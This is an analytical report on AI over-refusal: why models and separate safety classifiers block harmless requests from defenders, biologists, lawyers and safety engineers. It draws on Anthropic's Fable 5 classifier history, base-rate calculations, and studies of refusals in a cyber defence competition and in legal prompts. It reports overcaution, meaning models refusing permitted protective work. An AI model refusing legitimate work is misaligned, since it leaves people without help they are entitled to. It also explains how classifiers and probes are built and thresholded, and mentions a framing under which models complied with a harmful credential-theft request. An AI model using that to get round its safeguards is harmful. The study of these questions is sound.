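It also weakens one piece of evidence for refusal triggers. Xue and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of harmless requests were closer to those of the triggers when it refused the requests than when it answered them. But they measured this at the end of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly the refusal signal. Because the trained model also refused nearly all the triggers, refused requests might resemble them there whatever their subject, so the refusal rates are stronger evidence.

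If the harmfulness signal is often right when the refusal is wrong, developers could use it to catch mistakes. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it that performed about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. However, the signal only measures whether a request resembles one group of examples more than another. The researchers also had to label each request as harmful or harmless in advance, and many dual-use requests have no correct label.

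### How recent models score

Recent models rarely refuse the harmless requests in their developers' standard tests. Claude Mythos Preview refused 0.06 percent of them, compared with 0.41 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Section 8 of its system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model). Mythos Preview responded safely to 97.8 percent of harmful requests, slightly below Opus 4.6's 99.3 percent, almost entirely because of requests about illegal and controlled substances.

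Later models seem similar. In June 2026, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and responds more safely to harmful ones.

These scores are averages over many subjects, and the errors are unevenly spread. In the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, false refusals were mainly responses to prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Safety engineers and security staff work on the first two subjects, so they may encounter far more refusals than the average suggests.

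Results on cybersecurity programming tasks are less reassuring. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the harmless ones. The trade-off Cui and colleagues measured in 2024 therefore persists in one of the fields where protective and harmful requests are most alike.

There is no sign that the standard tests include anything like a hazard analysis. Anthropic says its own tests cover its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. The usage policy covers dangerous subjects, but a question about one differs from a table of every way a plant can fail. A system card from February 2026 lists a separate, experimental set of harder harmless requests, which suggests that the standard ones had become too easy to reveal much.

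The public test sets have the same gap. Röttger and colleagues wrote single-sentence questions, while Cui and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues generated their prompts from harmful material. None started from engineers' documents, so a model could answer nearly every question in these tests and still refuse to fill in a failure table. Requests from people doing protective work, such as those in a study of a cyber defence competition, are a more direct test.

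## How separate classifiers decide what to block

Because a safety classifier is separate from the model it guards, its developer can make it stricter or looser without retraining the model. Anthropic has published much of its method, and in 2026 it explained why it was deliberately blocking many harmless requests to one of its models.

### From written rules to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds a classifier, with chemical weapons as the main example. The developers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should block and allow. Harmful entries include acquiring, purifying and mass-producing restricted chemicals, while harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry and naming common medications.

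A language model without safety training then writes requests that fit the entries on both lists, along with answers. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples for variety, mix in a large pool of ordinary requests, and train another language model on the whole set to tell harmful text from harmless text.

The trained classifier scores a text by estimating the probability that it is harmful. In the 2025 design, one classifier scored the request and another scored the answer as the model wrote it, updating the score after every word or part of a word. If the score rose above a fixed threshold, the answer stopped there.

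Developers choose the threshold, which sets the balance between false positives and false negatives. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, including a rise in refusals of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench's harmless prompts and half a point on ordinary multi-turn conversations. Among the settings within those limits, they picked the one that caught the most attacks.

Adding the examples based on the harmless list made the classifiers more than 40 percent better at stopping attacks, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking more of it. Xue and colleagues' 248 matched examples helped their model in a similar way.

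The classifiers also worked less well when the researchers built them from a model that already had safety training. Sharma and colleagues suspect such a model may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, while their rules covered only chemical weapons.

Running a full classifier on every conversation is expensive, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a cheap first check called a probe. The probe takes the list of numbers with which the guarded model represents a text and turns it into a score:

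score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the results over neighbouring words so that one word with a misleadingly high result could not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

If the probe's score is high, a stronger classifier reads the request and the answer together and makes the final decision. The probe can therefore flag many harmless requests without causing them to be refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the two-stage system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests over a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the 2025 design had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design for Google's models,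 in which a probe has two thresholds and a language model that uses more compute can handle the cases between them.

Both of Anthropic's low rates come from classifiers that screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Very few people ask about anything close to these weapons. Many more harmless requests come close to what a classifier for cybersecurity or biology in general is meant to block.

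Claude's classifiers also check the files Claude reads, so an engineer who asks for a summary of a project folder can trigger a block because the folder contains a hazard report, even if the request has nothing to do with hazards.

After a fallback, Claude's apps stay on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation. The engineer can switch back, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the same safeguards may cause another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. Software that uses Claude through Anthropic's programming interface falls back to another model only if its developer has set that up.

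When a classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, falling back to another model does less harm than refusing, but it can also make the mistake harder to notice. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Independent testers of Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

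### Why most blocks can be errors

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it blocks something, because harmful requests are rare. The share of requests that are harmful is the base rate. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a model gets 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

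| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 1,000 | about 1,095 |
| Let through | 5 | about 998,900 | about 998,905 |
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

About 91 percent of the blocks are errors (1,000 out of 1,095). In general, if b is the base rate, t is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then:

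share of blocks that are errors = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + tb)

Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, about 91 percent of its blocks would still be errors. A higher base rate would reduce that share much more. If 1 percent of requests were harmful, the same classifier would block 9,500 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of its blocks would be errors.

The 0.1 percent in this example is realistic for a narrow classifier. In some of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of ordinary chats.

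A developer who looks only at the average error rate of 0.1 percent can also miss a very high rate in one field. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 errors occur in a small field, such as chemical plant safety, with 1,000 harmless requests. The classifier then blocks half of the harmless requests in that field, while the overall error rate stays at 0.1 percent.

The errors probably fall on this field because the harmful requests look like its work, but that doesn't change the result much. Even if all 100 harmful requests looked exactly like plant safety work, the classifier would block 95 of them along with 500 harmless requests from the field, so 84 percent of the blocks there would be errors.

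Sharma and colleagues found that their own classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, but by 3.4 points in 1,000 conversations about chemistry. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26 percent of those in GPQA, a much harder science test.

The classifiers probably made these errors because they didn't understand advanced chemistry well enough to tell which of it was dangerous. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of them, which is a hopeful sign. But if errors increase with the difficulty of the question, they will affect experts most, including those who work on chemical hazards.

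### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic at first offered only to a small group of security organisations and infrastructure providers because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. To offer the model to everyone else, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Blocked requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. (It also restricted some work on AI development, at first without telling users.)

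According to SC Media, Anthropic trained the new classifiers on "violative cyber exchanges" and on attacks that its own automated systems had generated.

Anthropic's classifiers had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, including many that Anthropic knew to be harmless. Anthropic said it broadened the block because well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research and because the model could now do real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this virus as a carrier, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

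Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company calls a safety margin in cybersecurity. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

Blocking a request that is probably harmless can make sense. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the damage if a harmful request gets through, and C the damage from blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means p is greater than C / (C + H). If H is 1,000 times C, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. A request that is 99 percent likely to be harmless still has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, about ten times that threshold.

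Anthropic has not published estimates of these harms, but its argument has the same form. The company says that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, while a blocked user gets an answer from a weaker model. It also says that building more precise classifiers first would have delayed the release for users in every field by weeks or months.

### Complaints about the first version

Anthropic's early data indicated that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback, but biologists and security staff soon complained. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported a post by Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who wrote that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger a warning. Other users reported that the model would not help edit an application security architect's résumé, and that a safeguard blocked a session in which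 the user had typed only "hello!"

These are individual reports, and nobody has shown what caused each block, but people at Anthropic also acknowledged the problem. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Goldman that the company had expected to block some harmless requests at first.

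A small outside test gives a clearer picture. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which names no author, put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
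| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36 percent means little by itself because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The differences between subjects are more informative, but with 15 questions each, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance.

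Anthropic had meant to block most biology, so the classifier may have been following broad rules when it blocked the test's biology prompts. The test's write-up instead describes these blocks as misfires and suggests that the classifier could not distinguish schoolwork from research. The result shows how much harmless biology the launch settings blocked, but it gives little evidence of how well the classifier could have done with narrower rules.

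The zero for computer security isn't very reassuring either, because exam questions cover concepts. Defenders give the model code, logs and working systems, which are much closer to what Anthropic designed its cyber classifiers to block.

### Four categories of cybersecurity work

After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. It has four categories:

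| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; writing or debugging malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Red-teaming; penetration testing; developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
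| Benign use | Debugging; log analysis; malware reverse engineering; disaster planning | Allow |

Red-teaming is blocked even though it is routine work for security professionals, because a classifier that reads only the text cannot reliably check who is doing the work or what authorisation they have.

The high-risk category includes security assessments of industrial control systems and of "safety instrumented systems", which automatically shut down a plant when something goes dangerously wrong. An engineer who asks whether an intruder could disable a refinery's emergency shutdown is doing valuable protective work. Anthropic intends to block that request, but disaster planning for the same refinery counts as benign.

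The line between benign and prohibited requests is also thin for malware. Reverse engineering, or taking a program apart to learn what it does, is benign, but debugging malware is prohibited. An analyst may need to do both, for example when they have to repair a broken sample before they can observe it running on an isolated test machine. The classifier has to distinguish two requests that contain the same malicious code and may differ by only a few words.

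The risk category of a request to find software flaws can depend on facts that are not in the request. Finding a flaw is low-risk if other widely available models could also find it, and high-risk otherwise. A user who asks Fable to check some code doesn't yet know which flaws it contains, so neither the user nor a classifier reading the request can reliably determine its category.

Defenders can still use the list to see what Anthropic intends and to tell whether a block follows the rules or is a mistake. If Fable blocks a red team, it is following the rules, so the red team's objection is to the rules themselves, whereas blocking someone who is analysing a log is a classifier error that better training could correct.

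### A stricter cyber classifier

The suspension had begun on 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one of its safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model had done only routine defensive work, which its safeguards blocked as a precaution. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and also described the work as defensive, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

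Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block that work, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The company acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Debugging is on Anthropic's own list of benign uses, so the company knowingly accepted more errors in the category it least wanted to block.

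In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that routine coding and debugging is "the daily work of defense", so a safeguard that interrupts it makes everyone's software less secure. Anthropic offers looser safeguards to users it has vetted, but she expects that most organisations, including those that most need help, will never qualify for Mythos. Meanwhile, attackers can use foreign models or ones that anyone can download.

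She compared the safeguards to the export controls of the 1990s, which led software companies to put weak encryption in browsers and web services, where criminals exploited it. She wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders.

In terms of the calculation above, Moussouris argues that C is larger and H smaller than Anthropic assumes. Blocking a defender can leave a flaw unrepaired, which is worse than a moment's annoyance. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, letting the request through does little extra damage. If H were only ten times C, the developer should block a request only when the chance of harm was above about 9 percent, and much of the safety margin would disappear.

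Her argument is strongest for work that many models can do. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests, so blocking that work on Fable gave little protection. The blocking also hindered defenders less than it might seem, because blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. However, a defender might then be left on that weaker model for the rest of the conversation.

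The argument is weaker for work that only the most capable models can do. An attacker cannot easily get that help elsewhere, so H may be very large. But C is also larger, because a defender who falls back to Opus loses the ability that made Fable worth using. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* calls Anthropic's caution understandable because Fable 5 can hack as well as Mythos without safeguards.

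Neither side has published an estimate of how many attacks the margin prevents or how many repairs it delays, so the right size for the margin is largely a matter of judgement.

### A narrower biology classifier

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that the company rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. The company then produced new training examples from the constitution and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, fallbacks on biology requests fell by about 85 percent.

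Users can now ask Fable about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85 percent figure is the drop in fallbacks since the launch version of the safeguard, which blocked almost everything. If there were 1,000 fallbacks before the change, there would now be about 150. The figure is not an error rate, because it does not measure how many of those 150 requests are harmless.

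The 85 percent reduction also doesn't show who benefited. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 850 of the 1,000 original fallbacks affected students and patients, and 150 affected professional researchers. Anthropic could reach 85 percent by unblocking all the students and patients and none of the researchers. The real split is unknown, but the announcement describes a change in roughly this direction.

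The figure also doesn't show how much better the classifier became at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic narrowed the rules and retrained the classifier at the same time, and the narrower rules would have reduced the fallbacks even if retraining had not improved the classifier. The company says it verified that the new version still generally blocks harmful requests and dual-use research, but it did not report how many the new version misses.

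Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the request was outside the subjects that the classifier should cover. Toxicology is a covered subject, so when Fable blocks a harmless request from a toxicologist who is testing whether a new drug is poisonous, Anthropic treats the block as correct.

Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. It makes sense for the rules to cover such subjects because a person with harmful aims could present dangerous work as research of this kind. But the examples also show how much valuable work the rules still exclude.

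### Later changes

Anthropic loosened the cyber safeguards in September, when it released Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Code users can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that now lets users look for flaws in software, though not write exploits for them. Penetration testing still causes a fallback, as does searching for flaws in compiled programs whose source code is unavailable.

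The same announcement describes the change as 60 percent fewer false positives, which is a different measure. The two figures would be close if nearly all interventions were errors, as in the base-rate example, but some of the blocks that disappeared were correct under the old rules. A defender who could not look for flaws in June but can now has benefited from a policy change, whether or not the classifier has become more accurate.

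Fable 5.2, released in November, still has these safeguards. Anthropic says the Fable models can help with routine cybersecurity, but tells users to expect "high fallback rates". Its billing rules suggest that the cyber classifiers remain less precise than the biology ones. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before an answer begins, explaining that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point.

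## What happens when defenders and safety engineers ask for help

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of US students keep a computer network running while professional attackers try to break in. The event is sanctioned and the students' job is to defend, so their requests to language models are about as clear a sample of protective work as researchers are likely to find. The requests also come from people who needed the answers, unlike the prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench.

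Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 of these requests and the replies from three models released in 2024. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2 percent. Refusal rates were 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 percent for GPT-4o and 6.6 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers.

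The rates varied far more by task than by model:

| Task | What the defender is doing | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening | Closing off ways into a machine before an attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | Working out what a malicious program does | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | Looking for weaknesses in the team's own systems | 22.7% |
| Incident response | Investigating and repairing a break-in | 18.9% |
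| Log analysis | Searching records of activity on the network | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse most often where defenders most need help. They explain the pattern by how much each task involves talking about attacks. That explanation fits malware, but it seems odd for system hardening, which is the most purely defensive task in the table and has the highest refusal rate.

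The 43.8 percent refusal rate for hardening may also be based on very few requests. Campbell and colleagues don't report how many requests each task had, so the rate could mean 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

The zero refusal rate for log analysis may not cover every request to analyze a log. The researchers sorted requests by keyword and put each one in the first category that matched, checking log analysis last. A student's request to search a log for malware would therefore count as malware analysis. A request to analyze an attack log like Hugging Face's would probably have been counted in one of the categories with a high refusal rate.

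Campbell and colleagues treat all 291 refusals as errors because every request came from the competition, but some requests were harder to judge than that suggests. One that they print in full was for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, as practice for a competition try-out. The student may well have had a good reason, but the tool would work just as well on somebody else's network, and Llama had no way to check whose network it was.

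### How the researchers counted refusals

A program searched the 2,390 replies for typical refusal phrases, such as "I can't help", and counted any reply containing one as a refusal. Nobody read all the replies. The count included flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, and answers too general to be useful. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, describes the 12.2 percent as outright refusals only, which doesn't match the paper's method.

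The list also included warnings such as "potentially malicious". A helpful reply about a suspicious file could easily contain those words, and the program would have counted it as a refusal. This may have inflated the refusal rate for malware analysis in particular.

Three of the researchers checked the program by reading 200 replies. The program flagged 50 percent as refusals and the researchers flagged 35 percent, and their labels matched on 80 percent. The program therefore wrongly flagged 35 replies and missed 5 real refusals. Campbell and colleagues take this to mean that their published rates are upper bounds.

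That conclusion is premature. The program flagged half of the 200 replies in the sample but only 12.2 percent of the full set, so the sample must have contained a much higher share of flagged replies than the full set. Suppose the researchers drew half of the sample from flagged replies and half from the rest. Then about 190 of the 291 flagged replies (65 percent) were real refusals, and the program missed about 105 more among the other 2,099 (5 percent). The total would be about 295, almost exactly the published number.

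This estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed refusals. But it suggests that the overall rate may be about right, even though the program often picked the wrong replies. Comparisons between groups of requests are less reliable, because the program may make more mistakes on some subjects than others.

### Attack vocabulary

Campbell and colleagues searched requests for eleven words common in descriptions of attacks, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5 percent of the requests that contained at least one of these words and 11.2 percent of the rest. In the summary, Campbell calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data.

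It cannot account for most of the refusals, though, because few requests contained the words. If x is the share that did, the overall refusal rate has to be:

30.5x + 11.2(1 − x) = 12.2

This gives an x of about 0.05, so only about 5 percent of the requests, or roughly 120, contained a listed word. The models refused about 36 of those, but seven in eight of all refusals were of requests with none of the words. If the words had made no difference, the overall refusal rate would have been 11.2 percent instead of 12.2.

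The researchers also tested how well different features of a request predict a refusal, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

| What the predictor knew | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole text and the researchers' labels | 0.842 |
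| Whole text | 0.827 |
| All of the researchers' labels | 0.669 |
| Which model replied | 0.623 |
| Attack words and claims of authorization | 0.572 |
| Type of task | 0.569 |

To use the whole text, the researchers converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A predictor trained on these lists ranked the pair correctly about 83% of the time, compared with only 57% when using the attack words and claims of authorization.

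A short list of rare words was bound to do badly on this test because it cannot rank the 95 percent of requests that contain none of them. By the published rates, about 12 percent of the refused requests and 4 percent of the answered ones contained an attack word. The refusal rate nearly triples when these words appear, but a predictor that used only them would have an AUC of about 0.54. Despite the low score, the words could still have a strong effect in the few requests that contain them.

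Campbell and colleagues infer that models refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones, which is what one would expect from refusal training. They found some direct support for this when they looked at the ten requests with the most similar embeddings to each request. Models had refused 32.7 percent of the neighbours of refused requests, compared with 12.3 percent of the neighbours of answered requests. However, they still answered about two thirds of the neighbours of refused requests.

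But an embedding captures wording as well as meaning, so it would reflect words such as "malware", "ransomware" and "vulnerability", which were not on the list of eleven. The results rule out those eleven words as the main cause of the refusals, but a much longer list might have been a far better predictor. Students in the same competition also tend to face the same problems, so the requests used to test the predictor may have closely resembled those used to train it.

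These results don't show what would happen to a request if only its vocabulary changed, because the study never tested that. Campbell and colleagues describe the requests without attack words as "semantically equivalent" to those with them, but they were different requests and may have been about less sensitive things. The paper's appendix introduces an experiment meant to test the effect of vocabulary by removing attack words from refused requests. Under the printed instructions, though, the rewriting model was to keep the attack words and remove only claims of authorization.

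The study also doesn't show whether refusals hurt the students. The researchers describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. Campbell and colleagues argue, as Moussouris does, that refusals favour attackers, who can turn to models without safeguards, but they did not measure this.

The three models are also old, and newer ones rarely refuse harmless requests on standard tests, though they still do worse on cybersecurity. The competition is therefore good evidence that models refused real defenders in 2024, but poor evidence of how often they do so now. The study examined the models' own replies, so its results cannot be compared directly with the complaints about Fable 5, where separate classifiers did most of the blocking.

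### When users explain their purpose

Some students told the models that they were on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned competition. The models refused requests with such claims of authorization more often than other requests (21.8 percent compared with 11.6 percent).

As with attack words, the sample was small, since the published rates imply that only a little over a hundred requests counted as claiming authorization. The program that identified them counted even a mention of "our network" or "pentest" (short for penetration test, an authorized attack). Some of these students were therefore not claiming authorization, and "pentest" could raise suspicion by itself.

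The study's most striking figure is also its least reliable. The refusal rate was 50 percent for requests with both an attack word and a claim of authorization, compared with 28.7 percent for those with an attack word alone. The combined rate was 30.5 percent, which implies that only about ten requests had both. The 50 percent would then represent about five refusals, and one different reply would have changed it by about ten points.

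Students may also have been more likely to explain themselves when asking for something sensitive. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove only the claims of authorization from each request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent.

This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but it has a flaw. The paper describes rewriting the requests that models had refused. A model's replies can vary between attempts, so some of those requests would probably have been answered on a second try even if unchanged. If the answered requests weren't also retried, the refusal rate could fall but not rise. Campbell and colleagues don't report resending the original wording for comparison. In the example they print, the rewriting model also changed other details of the student's purpose.

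A more careful experiment had a similar result. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that courts and law firms might run on their own machines to keep case files private. They took 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, on subjects such as violence and illegal acts, and sent each several times with different introductions. One introduced the user as a defence lawyer, and another as legal counsel to a national supreme court. The researchers adapted the second from wording used at such a court.

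Both introductions increased refusals in three of the four models, usually by a factor of 2 to 20. The fourth, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without an introduction, and adding one changed little. The prompts stayed the same, so the difference cannot come from lawyers asking about more sensitive things. The models ran locally with no outside filter, so the refusals came from the models themselves.

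Kucherenko and colleagues then tried real documents. They split the factual sections of 200 Swiss criminal judgments into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information, with and without the supreme-court introduction:

| Language | Llama 3.1 | Apertus | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.8% → 69.0% | 1.4% → 3.9% | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| French | 12.5% → 23.4% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.1% |
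| German | 25.6% → 28.5% | 0.8% → 2.5% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

The claim added 50 percentage points to Llama's refusal rate in English and 3 in German. This gap looks more like a by-product of training, which often covers some languages better than others, than a judgment about whether to believe the user, which should hardly depend on language. The effect also depends on the material. With the introduction, Gemma refused more OR-Bench prompts but almost none of the court texts.

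The researchers did not compare these results with those from an introduction irrelevant to the request, so some of the increase may come from adding any sentence at all. Mentioning legal work could also lead a model to treat the request as one for legal advice, which it may have learned to decline for other reasons.

A 2025 forum post, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, reports a smaller experiment in which the user gave a reason but claimed no special authority. To build a set of harmless prompts matching a set of harmful ones, the author asked four models to rewrite each harmful request as a safe one of the same length and technical level. The author ran the same 100 items three times on each model. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave incomplete or poor answers,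 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task.

The desired output was harmless, although each model had to read a harmful request to produce it. One person ran this test on four models that are now old, and two of them did not refuse more often. The test shows that the effect can occur outside cybersecurity and law, but gives little idea of how common it is.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may signal that the request is sensitive, since people rarely justify ordinary requests such as asking for a recipe. Or models may have learned to associate claims of authorization with attacks, because attackers often make false ones. The legal experiment gives some reason to think the second explanation is incomplete. Gemma and Apertus refused more often when the user politely claimed to work for a court than when the introduction openly told them to ignore their restrictions.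 A model that had learned to detect manipulation should refuse at least as often after the open attempt, although that attempt may sometimes have worked, which would have reduced refusals.

### What an unverified claim is worth

A claim of authorization is weak evidence because it costs nothing to make. How much it should change a safeguard's estimate of harm depends on how often attackers and defenders each make it:

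odds of harm after the claim = odds of harm before × (share of harmful requests with the claim ÷ share of harmless requests with the claim)

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. If 5 percent of the requests in each group include a claim of authorization, that makes 5 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. A request with the claim then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the same as for all requests. The claim doesn't help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so the safeguard should ignore it.

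There is a reasonable argument for going further and treating the claim as a warning sign. If half of attackers used it, 50 harmful requests would contain the claim, and the chance of harm would rise to about 1 in 1,000. The user would still almost certainly be innocent, but a developer with a large safety margin might block a request at that level of risk.

Attackers choose what to claim based on how the safeguard reacts. If it penalises claims of authorization, attackers can stop making them and lose nothing. Many defenders will keep making them because they are true and because guides to using language models recommend stating one's role. If only 1 percent of attackers still made the claim, it would appear in 1 harmful request and about 50,000 harmless ones. A request with the claim would then be only a fifth as likely to be harmful as the average request, yet the safeguard would still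 penalise it.

The opposite policy fails similarly, since attackers would all claim authorization if it got them more lenient treatment. Ignoring the claim avoids both problems because it gives attackers no reason to make the claim or leave it out, and it doesn't disadvantage honest users.

This argument assumes that attackers adapt. Some instead keep copying old prompts that falsely claim authorization. Penalizing that claim might work against them for a while, but a developer would need to know how often real attackers and real defenders make it. The competition study can't provide that because it contains no attackers, and a collection of known attacks can't because it leaves out honest users. A model trained mainly on such a collection would learn that claims of authorization accompany harm, whether or not that is true among its actual users.

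In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) also conclude that stated purpose is an unreliable basis for refusing. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company. In one of their examples, three leading models were asked to collect passwords and keys from a company's cloud storage and then delete the activity logs. The models refused when the request had one introduction and complied when it had another. The experts who assessed the request saw little defensive value in it, so the models arguably should have refused both versions.

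They propose instead to judge a request by what it would accomplish. Experts ignore the stated purpose and rate how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much damage that attack could do, how much skill the work takes, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Claiming authorization therefore neither helps an attacker nor hurts a defender.

Ignoring every statement of purpose may go too far, though. The refused version in the example had an openly malicious introduction. Admitting bad intentions is much better evidence than claiming good ones, because harmless users seldom have a reason to do it. A safeguard can sensibly count such an admission against the user, even if few attackers are careless enough to make one.

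### Hazard analyses written with AI

Safety engineers began trying out language models soon after ChatGPT appeared. In an early study, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), researchers used ChatGPT to suggest lines of inquiry about the hazards of a water heater, and a human analyst decided what to keep. Later studies gave models more of the work and provide some indirect evidence about refusals.

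In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) had GPT-4 write fault trees for four systems. The unwanted events included an aircraft losing its brakes, a poor response to a gas leak and a tank overflowing. They ran each case 15 to 20 times and describe the problems in detail. GPT-4 left out causes, stopped too early and confused AND with OR. For example, one aircraft needed both of its air-conditioning units to keep the cabin supplied, so the failure of either was enough to cause the accident, but GPT-4 kept writing that both had to fail.

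Clegg and colleagues usually needed 5 to 10 attempts to get a usable tree. They don't mention any refusals on safety grounds, although every request asked the model to list ways to cause an accident. They write once that the model "refused" to change its analysis, meaning that it repeated a mistake when they questioned it.

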